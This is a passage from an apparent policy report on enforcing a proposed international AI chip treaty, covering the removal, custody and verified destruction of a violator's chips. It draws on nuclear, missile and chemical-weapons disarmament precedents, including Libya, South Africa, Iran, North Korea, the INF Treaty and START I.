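Crews could save space by removing only the circuit boards that hold the chips and leaving the rest of each server behind. But this would be slower and more likely to damage the hardware, and the owner would keep 1,250 servers that need only new boards. The MIRI draft would also allow crews to take the power supplies and cooling units, which would require many more lorries.

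Newer chips are easier to ship. The same capacity in B200s would fill 56 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At 1.36 tonnes each, the racks would weigh about 76 tonnes, roughly a third as much as the H100 servers. But they are liquid-cooled, so technicians would have to drain the coolant first.

### How Libya gave up its nuclear equipment

Libya let foreign teams pack and remove an entire weapons programme in 2004. The political bargain took nine months to reach, according to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), which draws on interviews with officials who took part. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. They asked for a sign of good faith, but the United States refused to concede anything until it could verify that the programmes were gone.

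The talks made little progress until October, when the United States and Britain, with German and Italian help, had the ship *BBC China* diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed five containers of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The parts were bound for Libya, and the shipping papers described them as used machine parts. About two weeks later, Libya let in American and British experts. During a second visit, in December, it acknowledged a nuclear weapons programme and 25 tons of mustard agent, a chemical weapon. On 19 December 2003 it publicly renounced both, expecting its isolation to end.

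The first removal came only weeks later, in late January 2004, when a US Air Force C-17 with its markings painted over landed at a former American base near Tripoli. Americans, Britons and Libyans loaded 17 pallets in almost five hours, according to Tobey (2014), in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*. The cargo weighed 55,000 pounds (about 25 tonnes) and included centrifuge rotors, missile guidance sets, documents and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich.

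The aircraft flew to Knoxville, Tennessee, and the cargo, which included four cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, went on by road to the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy's *Presidential Directed Mission Requiring Authorization of National Security Provisions* explains that the US government had to exempt the shipment from its normal packaging rules, a waiver that AI chips would not need.

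Most of the equipment left by sea in March. Donald Mahley, who led the American team, had eight days to load 55 truckloads onto a commercial ship, the *Industrial Challenger*. In the first three days, Libyan drivers delivered only ten. Mahley complained to Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, and after midnight the Libyans closed Tripoli's roads between the depots and the docks to civilian traffic. The rest arrived on time, and the ship reached Wilmington, North Carolina, two weeks later. Tobey puts its cargo at 1,000 tons, including five Scud-C missiles and their launchers. Arab News (2004) reported the White House's figure at the time as 500 tons. By either figure, the cargo was far heavier than 1,250 packed servers.

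The United States rewarded Libya in stages after the equipment was removed. In September 2004 it renewed commercial air links and restored access to $1.3 billion in frozen assets, according to Fox News. It took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. A chip treaty could follow the same sequence by releasing withheld licences or ending an embargo as each batch of hardware arrived.

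The Libyan case is more useful for planning the logistics of removal than for predicting whether a state would agree to it. Libya had never got its centrifuge programme working, so it gave up equipment of little immediate use, whereas a state with 10,000 running H100s would be giving up something valuable. The bargain also looked worse after NATO helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

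Libya's government let a foreign team do much of the packing because it wanted the matter finished quickly and had little experience of such work. The United States also wanted the equipment as evidence about the Pakistani-led network that had sold it. The United States or China would be very unlikely to let the other's air force collect its servers. A smaller state might accept a foreign team, particularly if, like Libya, it could have the aircraft's markings painted over.

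### What an honest-looking surrender can leave out

Libya's surrender was incomplete. The government that followed Gaddafi acknowledged chemical munitions he had never declared, and the destruction of the chemical arsenal finished only in January 2014. Libya had under-reported before. In 2004 it admitted importing 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate between 1978 and 1981, though it had declared only 1,000, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*.

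The same problem would arise at the example site. Inspectors can verify that 10,000 chips left the building, but to know whether those were all the chips, they need a separate figure for how many the state acquired:

chips missing = chips acquired − chips present − chips scrapped − chips passed on.

Suppose that sales records show 12,000 H100s. Inspectors find 10,000, the operator shows them 400 broken ones, and another 600 are in a declared facility elsewhere. More than 90% of the chips are then accounted for, but the 1,000 still missing could together perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach the treaty's ceiling in under 12 days.

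The scrap figure needs particular care because H100s fail fairly often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them in 2024, it had more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them from faulty chips or chip memory. An operator with 10,000 chips could plausibly report several hundred failures a year. Inspectors should accept a failure only if the operator can produce the dead chip or the maker confirms that it came back for repair.

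Electricity bills give a second, rough estimate of the number of chips. At a site with 10,000 chips, a 5% error in the assumed power per chip puts the count off by about 500.

The number of chips acquired worldwide is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house just 15% of them, partly because it looked only for large sites. A government with access to company records would find more. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

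Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on what a hidden programme could have, and a high one, since a million H100s would fill 100 sites like the one in the example.

Chips are much harder to find by looking at buildings when the sites are smaller. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for three site sizes, along with the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The times assume the same useful speed per chip as before.

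| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 m² | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | About 16 kW | Two servers | 2 years |

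The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin, as it comes from one test of a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that hid its cooling equipment might evade them even at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders couldn't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

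If a violator split its chips among small sites, they would perform somewhat worse because they would have to exchange results over slow connections. But methods for training across several sites are improving, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. The two approaches work best together. Inspectors who search buildings and find nothing cannot rule out hidden chips, but they can learn from sales records that, for example, 1,000 chips with known serial numbers are missing.

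A cooperative host can narrow the search considerably by letting inspectors see the power company's customer records, question engineers and delivery drivers, and choose which buildings to visit. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and domestic police to locate chips by combining such sources, including whistleblowers. Staff may be the best source, since someone had to install the missing chips. The host could protect and reward anyone who comes forward, and drop charges against employees who only followed orders.

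### How inspectors tested South Africa's declaration

South Africa is the standard case of inspectors checking whether a state had declared everything. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Workers took the weapons apart, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without mentioning that they had existed. That autumn it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. The agency's member states asked it to check that the inventory was complete as well as accurate, which was a much bigger job than weighing the material on the list.

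Inspectors worked backwards from the plant that had enriched the uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs. Enrichment concentrates it in a small product and leaves a large amount of waste that contains less of it. None of the uranium-235 disappears, so

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste.

Inspectors could use old operating logs and measurements of the waste to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant should have produced, and compare this with what South Africa had declared.

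The method is sensitive to small errors. For every 300 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in its uranium-235 content changes the result by 30 kg, more than the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The first calculations showed apparent discrepancies, and inspectors went through years of records and interviewed former staff to reduce them. In 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

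De Klerk revealed the weapons in March 1993. South Africa had by then destroyed most of the design documents, which removed a danger but also some of the evidence. The IAEA brought in weapons specialists, who visited the former weapons sites and checked the surviving records of how workers had dismantled the bombs. South Africa let them go where they asked, within reason. Later that year the agency concluded, without claiming certainty, that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

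Chips are easier to count than uranium because each is a separate object with its own serial number, whereas a plant's uranium output may have to be estimated to the nearest 30 kg. But chips are harder to trace. South Africa's weapons-grade uranium came from a single plant that the state controlled, while a violator could buy chips from dozens of dealers in several countries, some of whom forge their paperwork.

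South Africa also had a strong reason to help, since it wanted to end its isolation and had nothing left to hide. The check still took about two years. The parties to a chip treaty could take the known chips away in ten days, but they should expect to spend much longer looking for others, and would have to decide what to do if some were never found. They could count every unexplained chip against the state, for example by withholding licences for an equal amount of its declared capacity. An honest government with poor records would sometimes be penalised for chips it had scrapped, but the rule would give every government a reason to keep its invoices.

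## Holding chips in supervised facilities

Custody leaves the chips intact but lets someone else decide who can use them. It suits the months when inspectors are still looking for missing chips or the parties are still arguing about what the state did, because the owner can get the chips back if the accusation fails. But the chips still work, so the violator may take them back.

As a penalty, custody also has to be harsher than the routine supervision that the MIRI draft imposes on every party.

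### Routine consolidation under Article V

Article V gives each party 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find its covered chip clusters and gather them in declared facilities. By the same deadline, the party must submit a register of every cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and network links, then update it at least every 90 days. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours. If a party spreads its chips over too many sites, the Technical Body can make it use fewer.

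In the draft's appendix on consolidation, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow about two years for clusters of 16 to 100, much longer than the 120-day deadline. A government that misses the deadline for a small cluster may just be slow, and the penalty rules should allow for that.

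Owners give up fairly little. Chips at sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay there once inspectors have secured the site. Clusters below 1,000 have to move into larger buildings, where their owners can still use them remotely. The notes to the treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site describe this as a modest burden, since cloud customers already use chips remotely.

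The example site is about the size that could have stayed in place. If the state had declared it, the owner could have kept running existing chatbots there. A penalty could, for instance, stop all use of the chips for a year or move them out of the owner's country.

### Four places to keep the chips

Breakout time here means the time from when the state defies the treaty until its chips finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The run takes 1.2 days, and the rest is the time needed to get hold of the chips and connect them.

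The simplest option is to seal the chips where they stand. Inspectors unplug the servers, seal the connectors and leave cameras behind. If the state later cuts the seals, and 20 pairs of technicians each restore 20 servers a day, they need

1,250 servers ÷ 400 servers per day ≈ 3 days,

so the breakout time is between four and five days. Inspectors could lengthen it by taking away the network switches. A fast network for 10,000 chips uses roughly 800 of them, which would fit in one or two lorries. Without a network, a single eight-chip server would need about four years to reach the ceiling. The state could buy new switches or use slower ones, so this probably gains weeks rather than years.

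A national facility with resident inspectors lets the chips keep working, but has the shortest breakout time of all. The chips already have power and a network, so the state only has to expel the inspectors and start a different job. Relying on visiting inspectors would be riskier still. During the 12 hours that a team might spend travelling from the airport, the chips could perform

43,200 seconds × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP,

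or 43% of the ceiling. If the building also held 90,000 other chips and the state took them all, it could reach the ceiling in under three hours.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network by dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data that groups would have to exchange to train a model together efficiently. One group on its own would need about 90 days to reach the ceiling. A state that wanted to go faster would have to rewire the building, which might take a week or two if it had the cables and switches ready.

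Once the chips are in a third country, the violator can get them back only with the host's consent or by military force. If the host did return them, packing would take ten days, travel a week and installation two or three weeks, for a breakout time of about five weeks. While the host held the chips, the owner could use them remotely, and the host could cut the connection at any time. But the host would have 10,000 extra chips in its territory, so it would need inspectors too. The owner would also have to trust the host with confidential data.

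An international body could run the site instead. Its premises would have legal protection, but they would still be on some state's land, and its guards could not stop that state's soldiers. Breakout time would therefore be days if the site were inside the violator's borders, and weeks or longer if it were outside them. The IAEA already owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for countries whose fuel supply fails. Donors gave $150 million to set up the reserve and run it for 20 years.

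Some proposals would put more than a violator's chips under international control. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Such a body could penalise a member by reducing its share of the computing power, without moving any hardware. But a host state that seized the consortium's main site would get the largest cluster in the world. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, addressed a similar danger by spreading the plants among countries, so that a state that seized the plants on its territory would face others with plants of their own. An AI consortium could likewise use several sites and let a minority of its members, perhaps 30%, switch off any site.

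Running the example's 10,000 chips in someone else's building would cost roughly $32 million a year. At $180 per kilowatt per month, about the market rate in the United States in 2025, rent for 10 MW comes to $22 million. Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour adds $7 million, and ten resident inspectors at $300,000 each add $3 million. If customers rented every chip at $2 an hour, the chips would bring in $175 million a year, so income from permitted work could easily cover the cost of custody.

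| Where the chips are | Breakout time | Yearly cost | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | 4 to 5 days; some weeks without network switches | About $2 million for guards and visits, plus the idle building | None |
| National facility with resident inspectors | 1.2 days; a week or two longer with network limits | About $32 million | Yes |
| Third country | About 5 weeks if the host returns them; otherwise until the state finds replacements | About $32 million, plus transport | Yes, remotely |
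| International site outside the violator's territory | As for a third country | About $32 million, plus roughly $100 million for any new building | Yes, under the body's rules |

Operating licences on the chips would add a second safeguard in all four places. Without licences, a state can keep idle chips at home or working chips abroad with little danger to other states, but if it keeps working chips at home, the others have almost no time to react.

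### Iran's centrifuges in Hall B

Iran's centrifuges are a close precedent for chips in custody, because people can count, disconnect, store and later reconnect both. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal Iran concluded with six major powers in 2015, Iran was to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. Of these, 5,060 would enrich uranium at Natanz, and the other 1,044 would stay at Fordow, an underground plant that was to become a research centre.

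Work began in October 2015. Iran at first removed about 147 of its basic IR-1 machines a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*, which is close to the 130 servers a day that ten teams might manage at the example site. Iran stored the machines in Hall B of the Natanz plant, under continuous IAEA monitoring, while the remaining machines ran in another hall there. The IAEA (2017) confirmed that the last surplus machines from Fordow arrived in January 2017, within the agreed year. Iran could take machines out of storage only to replace broken ones, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

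The Department of Energy (2017) put Iran's breakout time, here the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon, at a year or more, even though Iran had more than 13,000 centrifuges stored in its own plant. Iran would have had to reinstall thousands of them. It had also given up 98% of its enriched uranium, most of which went to Russia by ship, so it would have had to start enriching almost from the beginning.

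Iran kept to these terms for a little over three years. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, so Iran spent the last of those years complying without much of the trade it had been promised. In May 2019 Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

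Reinstalling centrifuges took Iran months. Before the deal, it had about 1,000 IR-2m machines, which enrich several times faster than the IR-1. In 2020 it began running one cascade, or linked group, of them in the underground plant at Natanz. By early February 2021 it had started another, with 174 machines, according to *Iran Deepens Breach of Nuclear Deal at Underground Enrichment Site* (Murphy, 2021). *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021) reported that in April the underground plant had up to 1,044 IR-2m machines and 348 of the newer IR-4. Iran had about as many IR-2m machines before the deal, so many of these probably came out of storage. By June 2025 Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges installed, more than before the deal, and many were better models.

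Monitoring of stored chips could fail as it did in Iran. After February 2021 the IAEA's cameras at some workshops kept recording, but Iran kept the memory cards and said it would hand them over only when the deal resumed, according to the International Crisis Group. Seals were more useful, because when Iran moved equipment for making centrifuge parts from Karaj to Natanz, the IAEA could tell from its intact seals that the machines were not running. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the deal. As a result, the IAEA lost its unbroken record of how many centrifuges Iran had made and where they were, which it calls "continuity of knowledge", and it says it cannot restore that record.

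The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. Once a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this process, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was valid. The IAEA's board has since asked the agency to report on six earlier resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment.

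After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors. An agreement reached in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections lasted only until November. A year after the bombing, the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or where its enriched uranium was, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Its last estimate of the uranium stockpile, from June 2025, included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June 2026, but no other declared facility in the three months the report covers.

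In November, the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days after that report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

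### North Korea's seals and missing parts

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors sealed the plant that separates plutonium from used fuel and stayed to monitor the site. About 8,000 used fuel rods, with enough plutonium for around five bombs, remained there in sealed canisters.

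The complex separated no plutonium during the eight years of the freeze, but the freeze then collapsed within weeks. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners soon suspended the oil deliveries. In late December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor in February 2003 and claimed that summer to have finished extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

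Negotiators wanted more than seals in the next agreement. North Korea shut the reactor down again in July 2007 and agreed to "disable" three facilities, which meant removing enough equipment that restarting them would take up to a year. Under American supervision, its workers dismantled parts of the fuel factory and the cooling system and began unloading the reactor's fuel. In June 2008 they blew up the cooling tower in front of foreign television crews.

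This arrangement also failed. North Korea halted the work in August 2008, complaining that the United States had not yet removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and resumed in October after Washington did so. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors permanently. By November it said it had extracted plutonium from the newly unloaded fuel. The reactor stayed off until 2013 and needed a new cooling system. Some of that delay may have been North Korea's choice, but the plant that extracted the plutonium had the least damage and restarted first.

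### What seals can and cannot do

In both countries, seals and cameras showed the outside world that the state was taking back its equipment, but did little to slow the process. Missing parts caused more delay. The state could not take back material that had left the country, although Iran could replace its exported uranium because it had kept the machines for making more.

For a chip treaty, this favours sending abroad whatever the violator would find hardest to replace. If an embargo works, that means the chips themselves. Sealing the chips in the violator's own country is still reasonable for a dispute of a few weeks, particularly if inspectors take away the network switches.

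Governments would also have much less time to respond with chips. If Iran had broken out of the 2015 deal, they would have had about a year, which is long enough for talks and new sanctions. With 10,000 sealed H100s in the violator's own building, they would have less than five days. The treaty would therefore have to specify in advance how governments will respond if a seal is broken or a camera fails. Cameras should send their pictures abroad continuously so that a state cannot withhold the recordings, as Iran did.

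Reversible measures can still be useful. Yongbyon would probably have produced plutonium for dozens of weapons if all its planned reactors had run during those eight years. Both arrangements broke down partly because the other side stopped providing a benefit, which was trade in one case and oil in the other. For chips in custody, the benefit could be income from permitted work, which the state would risk losing if it seized them. That income would have to be protected from unrelated disputes, or the state would have little reason to count on it.

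### Terms of release

Since the MIRI draft has no conditions for returning hardware, negotiators would have to write them. Inspectors should be able to check each condition. They can't measure a state's good faith, but they can establish that it has:

- explained what happened to every chip it acquired, as far as records allow;
- handed over the logs and storage drives that show what the chips were used for;
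- given up or deleted, under supervision, any model trained above the treaty's limits;
- made it a crime to hold an undeclared cluster, if it had not already done so;
- prepared a monitored facility for the returning chips.

Deletion is the weakest item on the list, since hidden copies may survive. If release required proof that no copies survived, the state would never get its chips back and would have no reason to cooperate. A fairer test is whether the logs, the drives and interviews with staff are consistent. Release also should not depend on explaining every missing chip. If 300 remain unexplained, the treaty body could return 9,700 and keep 300.

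Returning the chips in stages would limit the damage from a mistake. A first batch of 2,500 would need 4.6 days to reach the training ceiling, almost four times as long as the whole stock would need. Inspectors could monitor that batch for three months before releasing the next. The treaty could also adopt the rule for Iran's stored centrifuges and let the owner exchange a failed chip in a declared cluster for a working one from custody. This would keep lawful services running without adding computing power.

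Who certifies that the state has met the conditions matters as much as the conditions. The 2015 Iran deal gave this job to technical staff at the IAEA. The United States and others began easing nuclear-related sanctions once the agency had certified that Iran had taken the agreed steps, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Under the MIRI draft, release would presumably need the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block the release of a smaller state's chips for years over an unrelated grievance.

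A procedure modelled on snapback could avoid this problem. The Technical Body would certify the facts, and the chips would be returned 30 days later unless both Council members objected. The treaty would have to exempt the certificate from the members' usual veto over the Technical Body. If the violator were on the Council, neither it nor its rival could credibly appoint the certifiers alone, so they might have to choose a panel together. Putting returned chips back into custody cannot wait 30 days, because the site could perform 26 times the maximum permitted computation in that time. Inspectors should be able to power off the chips before any dispute is resolved.

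### When the dispute outlasts the chips

Uranium and plutonium lose almost none of their usefulness to a bomb-maker in ten years of storage, but AI chips lose most of their commercial value in a few. Suppose that the resale price falls by 30% a year. Hardware worth $300 million at the start is then worth

$300 million × 0.7³ ≈ $103 million

after three years. An owner who wins the case at that point has still lost nearly $200 million, apart from any compensation. The threat of keeping the chips also gets weaker, since a state will concede less to recover old hardware than new.

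Chips in storage don't become less dangerous as their price falls. An H100 is as fast after three years in a sealed room as it was before, and the treaty's ceiling is a fixed number of operations. The treaty body therefore shouldn't relax its conditions just because the price has dropped. Article V already treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the Technical Body has certified their destruction.

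One remedy is to let the chips do permitted work while the dispute continues and hold the income in an account that neither side can access. This preserves much of the chips' value, but they should be kept abroad because a state could quickly misuse them at home. Another remedy is to sell the chips early to an owner in good standing and hold the money instead. American courts can already order such a sale when seized property is deteriorating or costs too much to store.

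The treaty should also set a deadline for the state to meet the conditions. If it has not met them after three years, for example, the treaty body could buy the chips at their remaining value and destroy them. The state could then not recover the chips, and nobody would have to guard them indefinitely. A rival might stall until the deadline passed, so delays caused by the treaty body rather than the accused state should not count toward it.

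## Destroying chips and proving that they are gone

A treaty body that destroys a violator's chips no longer has to guard them, but it can't return them if the accusation turns out to be unfounded. It therefore needs a reason to destroy them rather than hold them, most obviously that it has nowhere safe to store them. A state that has given notice of withdrawal, or has already cut the seals, could get sealed chips running again within days, and it may refuse to let them leave the country intact.

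Destruction also keeps the accuser from benefiting, because no one can use shredded chips. If the United States or China took 10,000 H100s from a company in the other country and kept them, it would gain a cluster that could exceed the treaty's training ceiling in little more than a day. Other parties would reasonably question its motives.

### How much time destruction gains

Once the chips are gone, the violator's breakout time depends on how quickly it can buy or make new ones. The Houston smuggling group handled about 7,000 chips in eight months, so a state that relied on one such group would need

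10,000 ÷ 7,000 × 8 months ≈ 11 months

to restock. A larger scheme could be much faster. The servers that US prosecutors say reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025 would have more than filled the example site. Without any embargo the delay would be trivial, since an industry that makes 5 million AI chips a year turns out 10,000 in about 18 hours.

Custody in a third country offers the same protection as destruction while the host keeps the chips, but destruction removes the risk that the host will return or lose them.

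Destroying one violator's chips would gain far less time than destroying every country's, because about 20 million other chips would remain for the violator to buy or steal. Scher and colleagues still rejected destroying every country's chips, partly because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use.

Destroying only some of a site's chips gains little time. The example site needs 1.2 days to reach the ceiling with 10,000 chips and 12 days with 1,000, so shredding the first 9,000 gains less than 11 days. The time reaches four months only when about 100 chips are left. Most of the benefit therefore comes from destroying the last few hundred chips, which are also the easiest to hide, whereas each missile a state destroys is one fewer it can fire.

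### The MIRI draft's rules for scrapping chips

Under Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party may destroy AI chips only under oversight and by a method that the Technical Body has approved. A destruction certificate records the result. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its components without permission.

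These rules apply to every party's scrapped chips, since an operator could easily hide working chips by falsely reporting them as broken. If an operator with 10,000 chips wrote off 500 and secretly moved them elsewhere, those 500 could together perform 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and reach the ceiling in about 23 days. The drawback is that honest operators must store their dead chips until an inspector comes.

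Negotiators writing the annex on approved methods could start from what recyclers already do.

### How recyclers destroy processors and memory

Companies that retire servers take the most care over storage drives, because they worry mostly about their data. A recycler feeds drives and circuit boards into a shredder, whose slow blades tear them into strips a few centimetres wide. For secret data, a second machine called a disintegrator chops the strips with fast knives until the pieces are small enough to fall through a screen. The US National Security Agency requires pieces no larger than 2 mm for solid-state storage, because an intact memory chip could still hold readable data. The fragments then go to a smelter, which melts them at over 1,000°C to recover copper and gold.

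The main concern with an unplugged H100 is that someone could make it compute again, more than that they could recover data from it. Damaging the circuit board doesn't rule that out. Reuters reported in 2025 that repair shops in China were fixing smuggled Nvidia AI chips in large numbers. Workshops there have also moved the processors of gaming cards onto new boards. The H100's processor is a single piece of silicon of about 8 square centimetres, and no workshop can mend it once it has cracked through. A drill or a hydraulic press can crack it through in seconds.

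Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each about a centimetre across, sit next to the processor. A coarse shredder might leave some of them whole. Removing used stacks cleanly is difficult, but this memory is scarce enough for people to try. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers had brought such memory into China inside packages that buyers could easily take apart. A shredder with a 5 mm screen would break every stack, so a treaty wouldn't need the slower cutting that a 2 mm limit requires.

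### What an inspector would have to see

Each H100 in the example site sits on its own small circuit board, or module, with eight modules in a server. Inspectors would test all eight while the server still works, using the signature and timed calculation that detect replicas. They would then watch technicians open the server, lift out the modules and carry them to the machine.

Inspectors have to keep each module in sight from the test until it is shredded. A dead H100 looks the same as a working one, so an operator could gain a lot by substituting a dead one on the way and keeping the working one. The simplest precaution is to put the shredder in the same room as the servers. Inspectors would check that the shredder was empty, watch each module go in and examine what came out.

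If one team needs an hour for each server, ten teams working ten-hour days would take

1,250 servers ÷ 100 servers per day = 12.5 days.

Inspectors can also weigh the modules before shredding and the fragments afterwards. If a module without its cooler weighs about 1 kg, the whole load weighs 10 tonnes, and a 1% weighing error would equal the weight of 100 modules. Inspectors would therefore detect a large theft by weighing, but they would still need to count the chips one by one.

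Chips that fail the test need closer inspection, because a replica would also fail. An X-ray can show whether a package contains a real processor, and the maker's technicians can open any that remain in doubt. The certificate should list each chip's serial number, test result, and time and method of destruction, and both the operator and the inspectors should sign it.

### Missiles under the INF Treaty

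Arms agreements offer more experience of destroying things in front of a rival. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 of these and the United States 846, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

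The treaty prescribed a method for each type of missile. Crews burned or blew up rocket stages and sliced cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They cut the launchers at places "that are not assembly joints", so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. The equivalent for a chip is to break the processor itself, because someone could replace a cut board or a missing cooler.

Before each elimination at a designated site, an inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of the items. When crews burned a rocket stage, the inspector had to watch it continuously until the fire was out. Both sides then confirmed the result in writing. The first American eliminations took place on 8 September 1988 at an army plant in Texas. Twelve Soviet inspectors watched from a concrete bunker about 240 metres away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Destroys 1st Nuclear Missiles*. Soviet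 inspectors also checked weights, and a photograph in the Federation of American Scientists' history shows one reading the scales before crews destroyed a Pershing II.

The treaty let owners keep more than the MIRI draft does. Each side could remove and keep the nuclear warhead devices and guidance parts before crushing the rest, so the treaty eliminated missiles but not the bombs they carried. Under a similar rule for chips, a party could keep the memory stacks and use them in new chips.

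The INF Treaty also required a party that lost a missile in an accident to report the loss within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the site. A chip treaty needs a similar rule for fires in data centres, because a state could claim that a fire had destroyed chips it had actually moved.

### Bombers under START I

The United States and the Soviet Union could check each other's bombers from space, so START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, relied heavily on satellites. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (Federation of American Scientists), crews eliminating a bomber had to cut off the tail, separate the wings and sever the rest of the fuselage. They had 60 days to finish and normally had to leave the remains in the open for another 90, unless inspectors came to confirm the result.

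The United States destroyed 365 B-52s at an air base in Arizona. A crane dropped a 5.9-tonne steel blade, which cut each aircraft into five pieces, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history*. The pieces lay there for three months so that Russian satellites could photograph them, and the Air Force then sold them for scrap. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that each aircraft took about 300 hours to prepare, because crews first removed the engines, other reusable parts and hazardous fluids. The cutting took a day.

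A bomber stopped counting towards the treaty's limits as soon as its tail came off, but a missile silo counted as loaded until crews destroyed it, even if it was empty. The stricter silo rule suits chips better because a broken chip may look exactly like a working one, whereas a bomber without a tail is obviously out of action.

Satellites could not confirm that the chips had been destroyed, because the fragments of 10,000 modules would fit in a single lorry and look like any other scrap. A laboratory could confirm that a handful of fragments came from H100s, but not that all 10,000 chips were in the pile. States without observers present would have to rely on recordings, certificates and the inspectors' word. The inspection teams should therefore include people from countries that distrust each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they inspected each other's weapons.

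### The chemical weapons stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and gave its parties ten years to destroy their stockpiles, but the work took 26. American workers destroyed the last declared munition, a nerve-agent rocket, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023) had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes.

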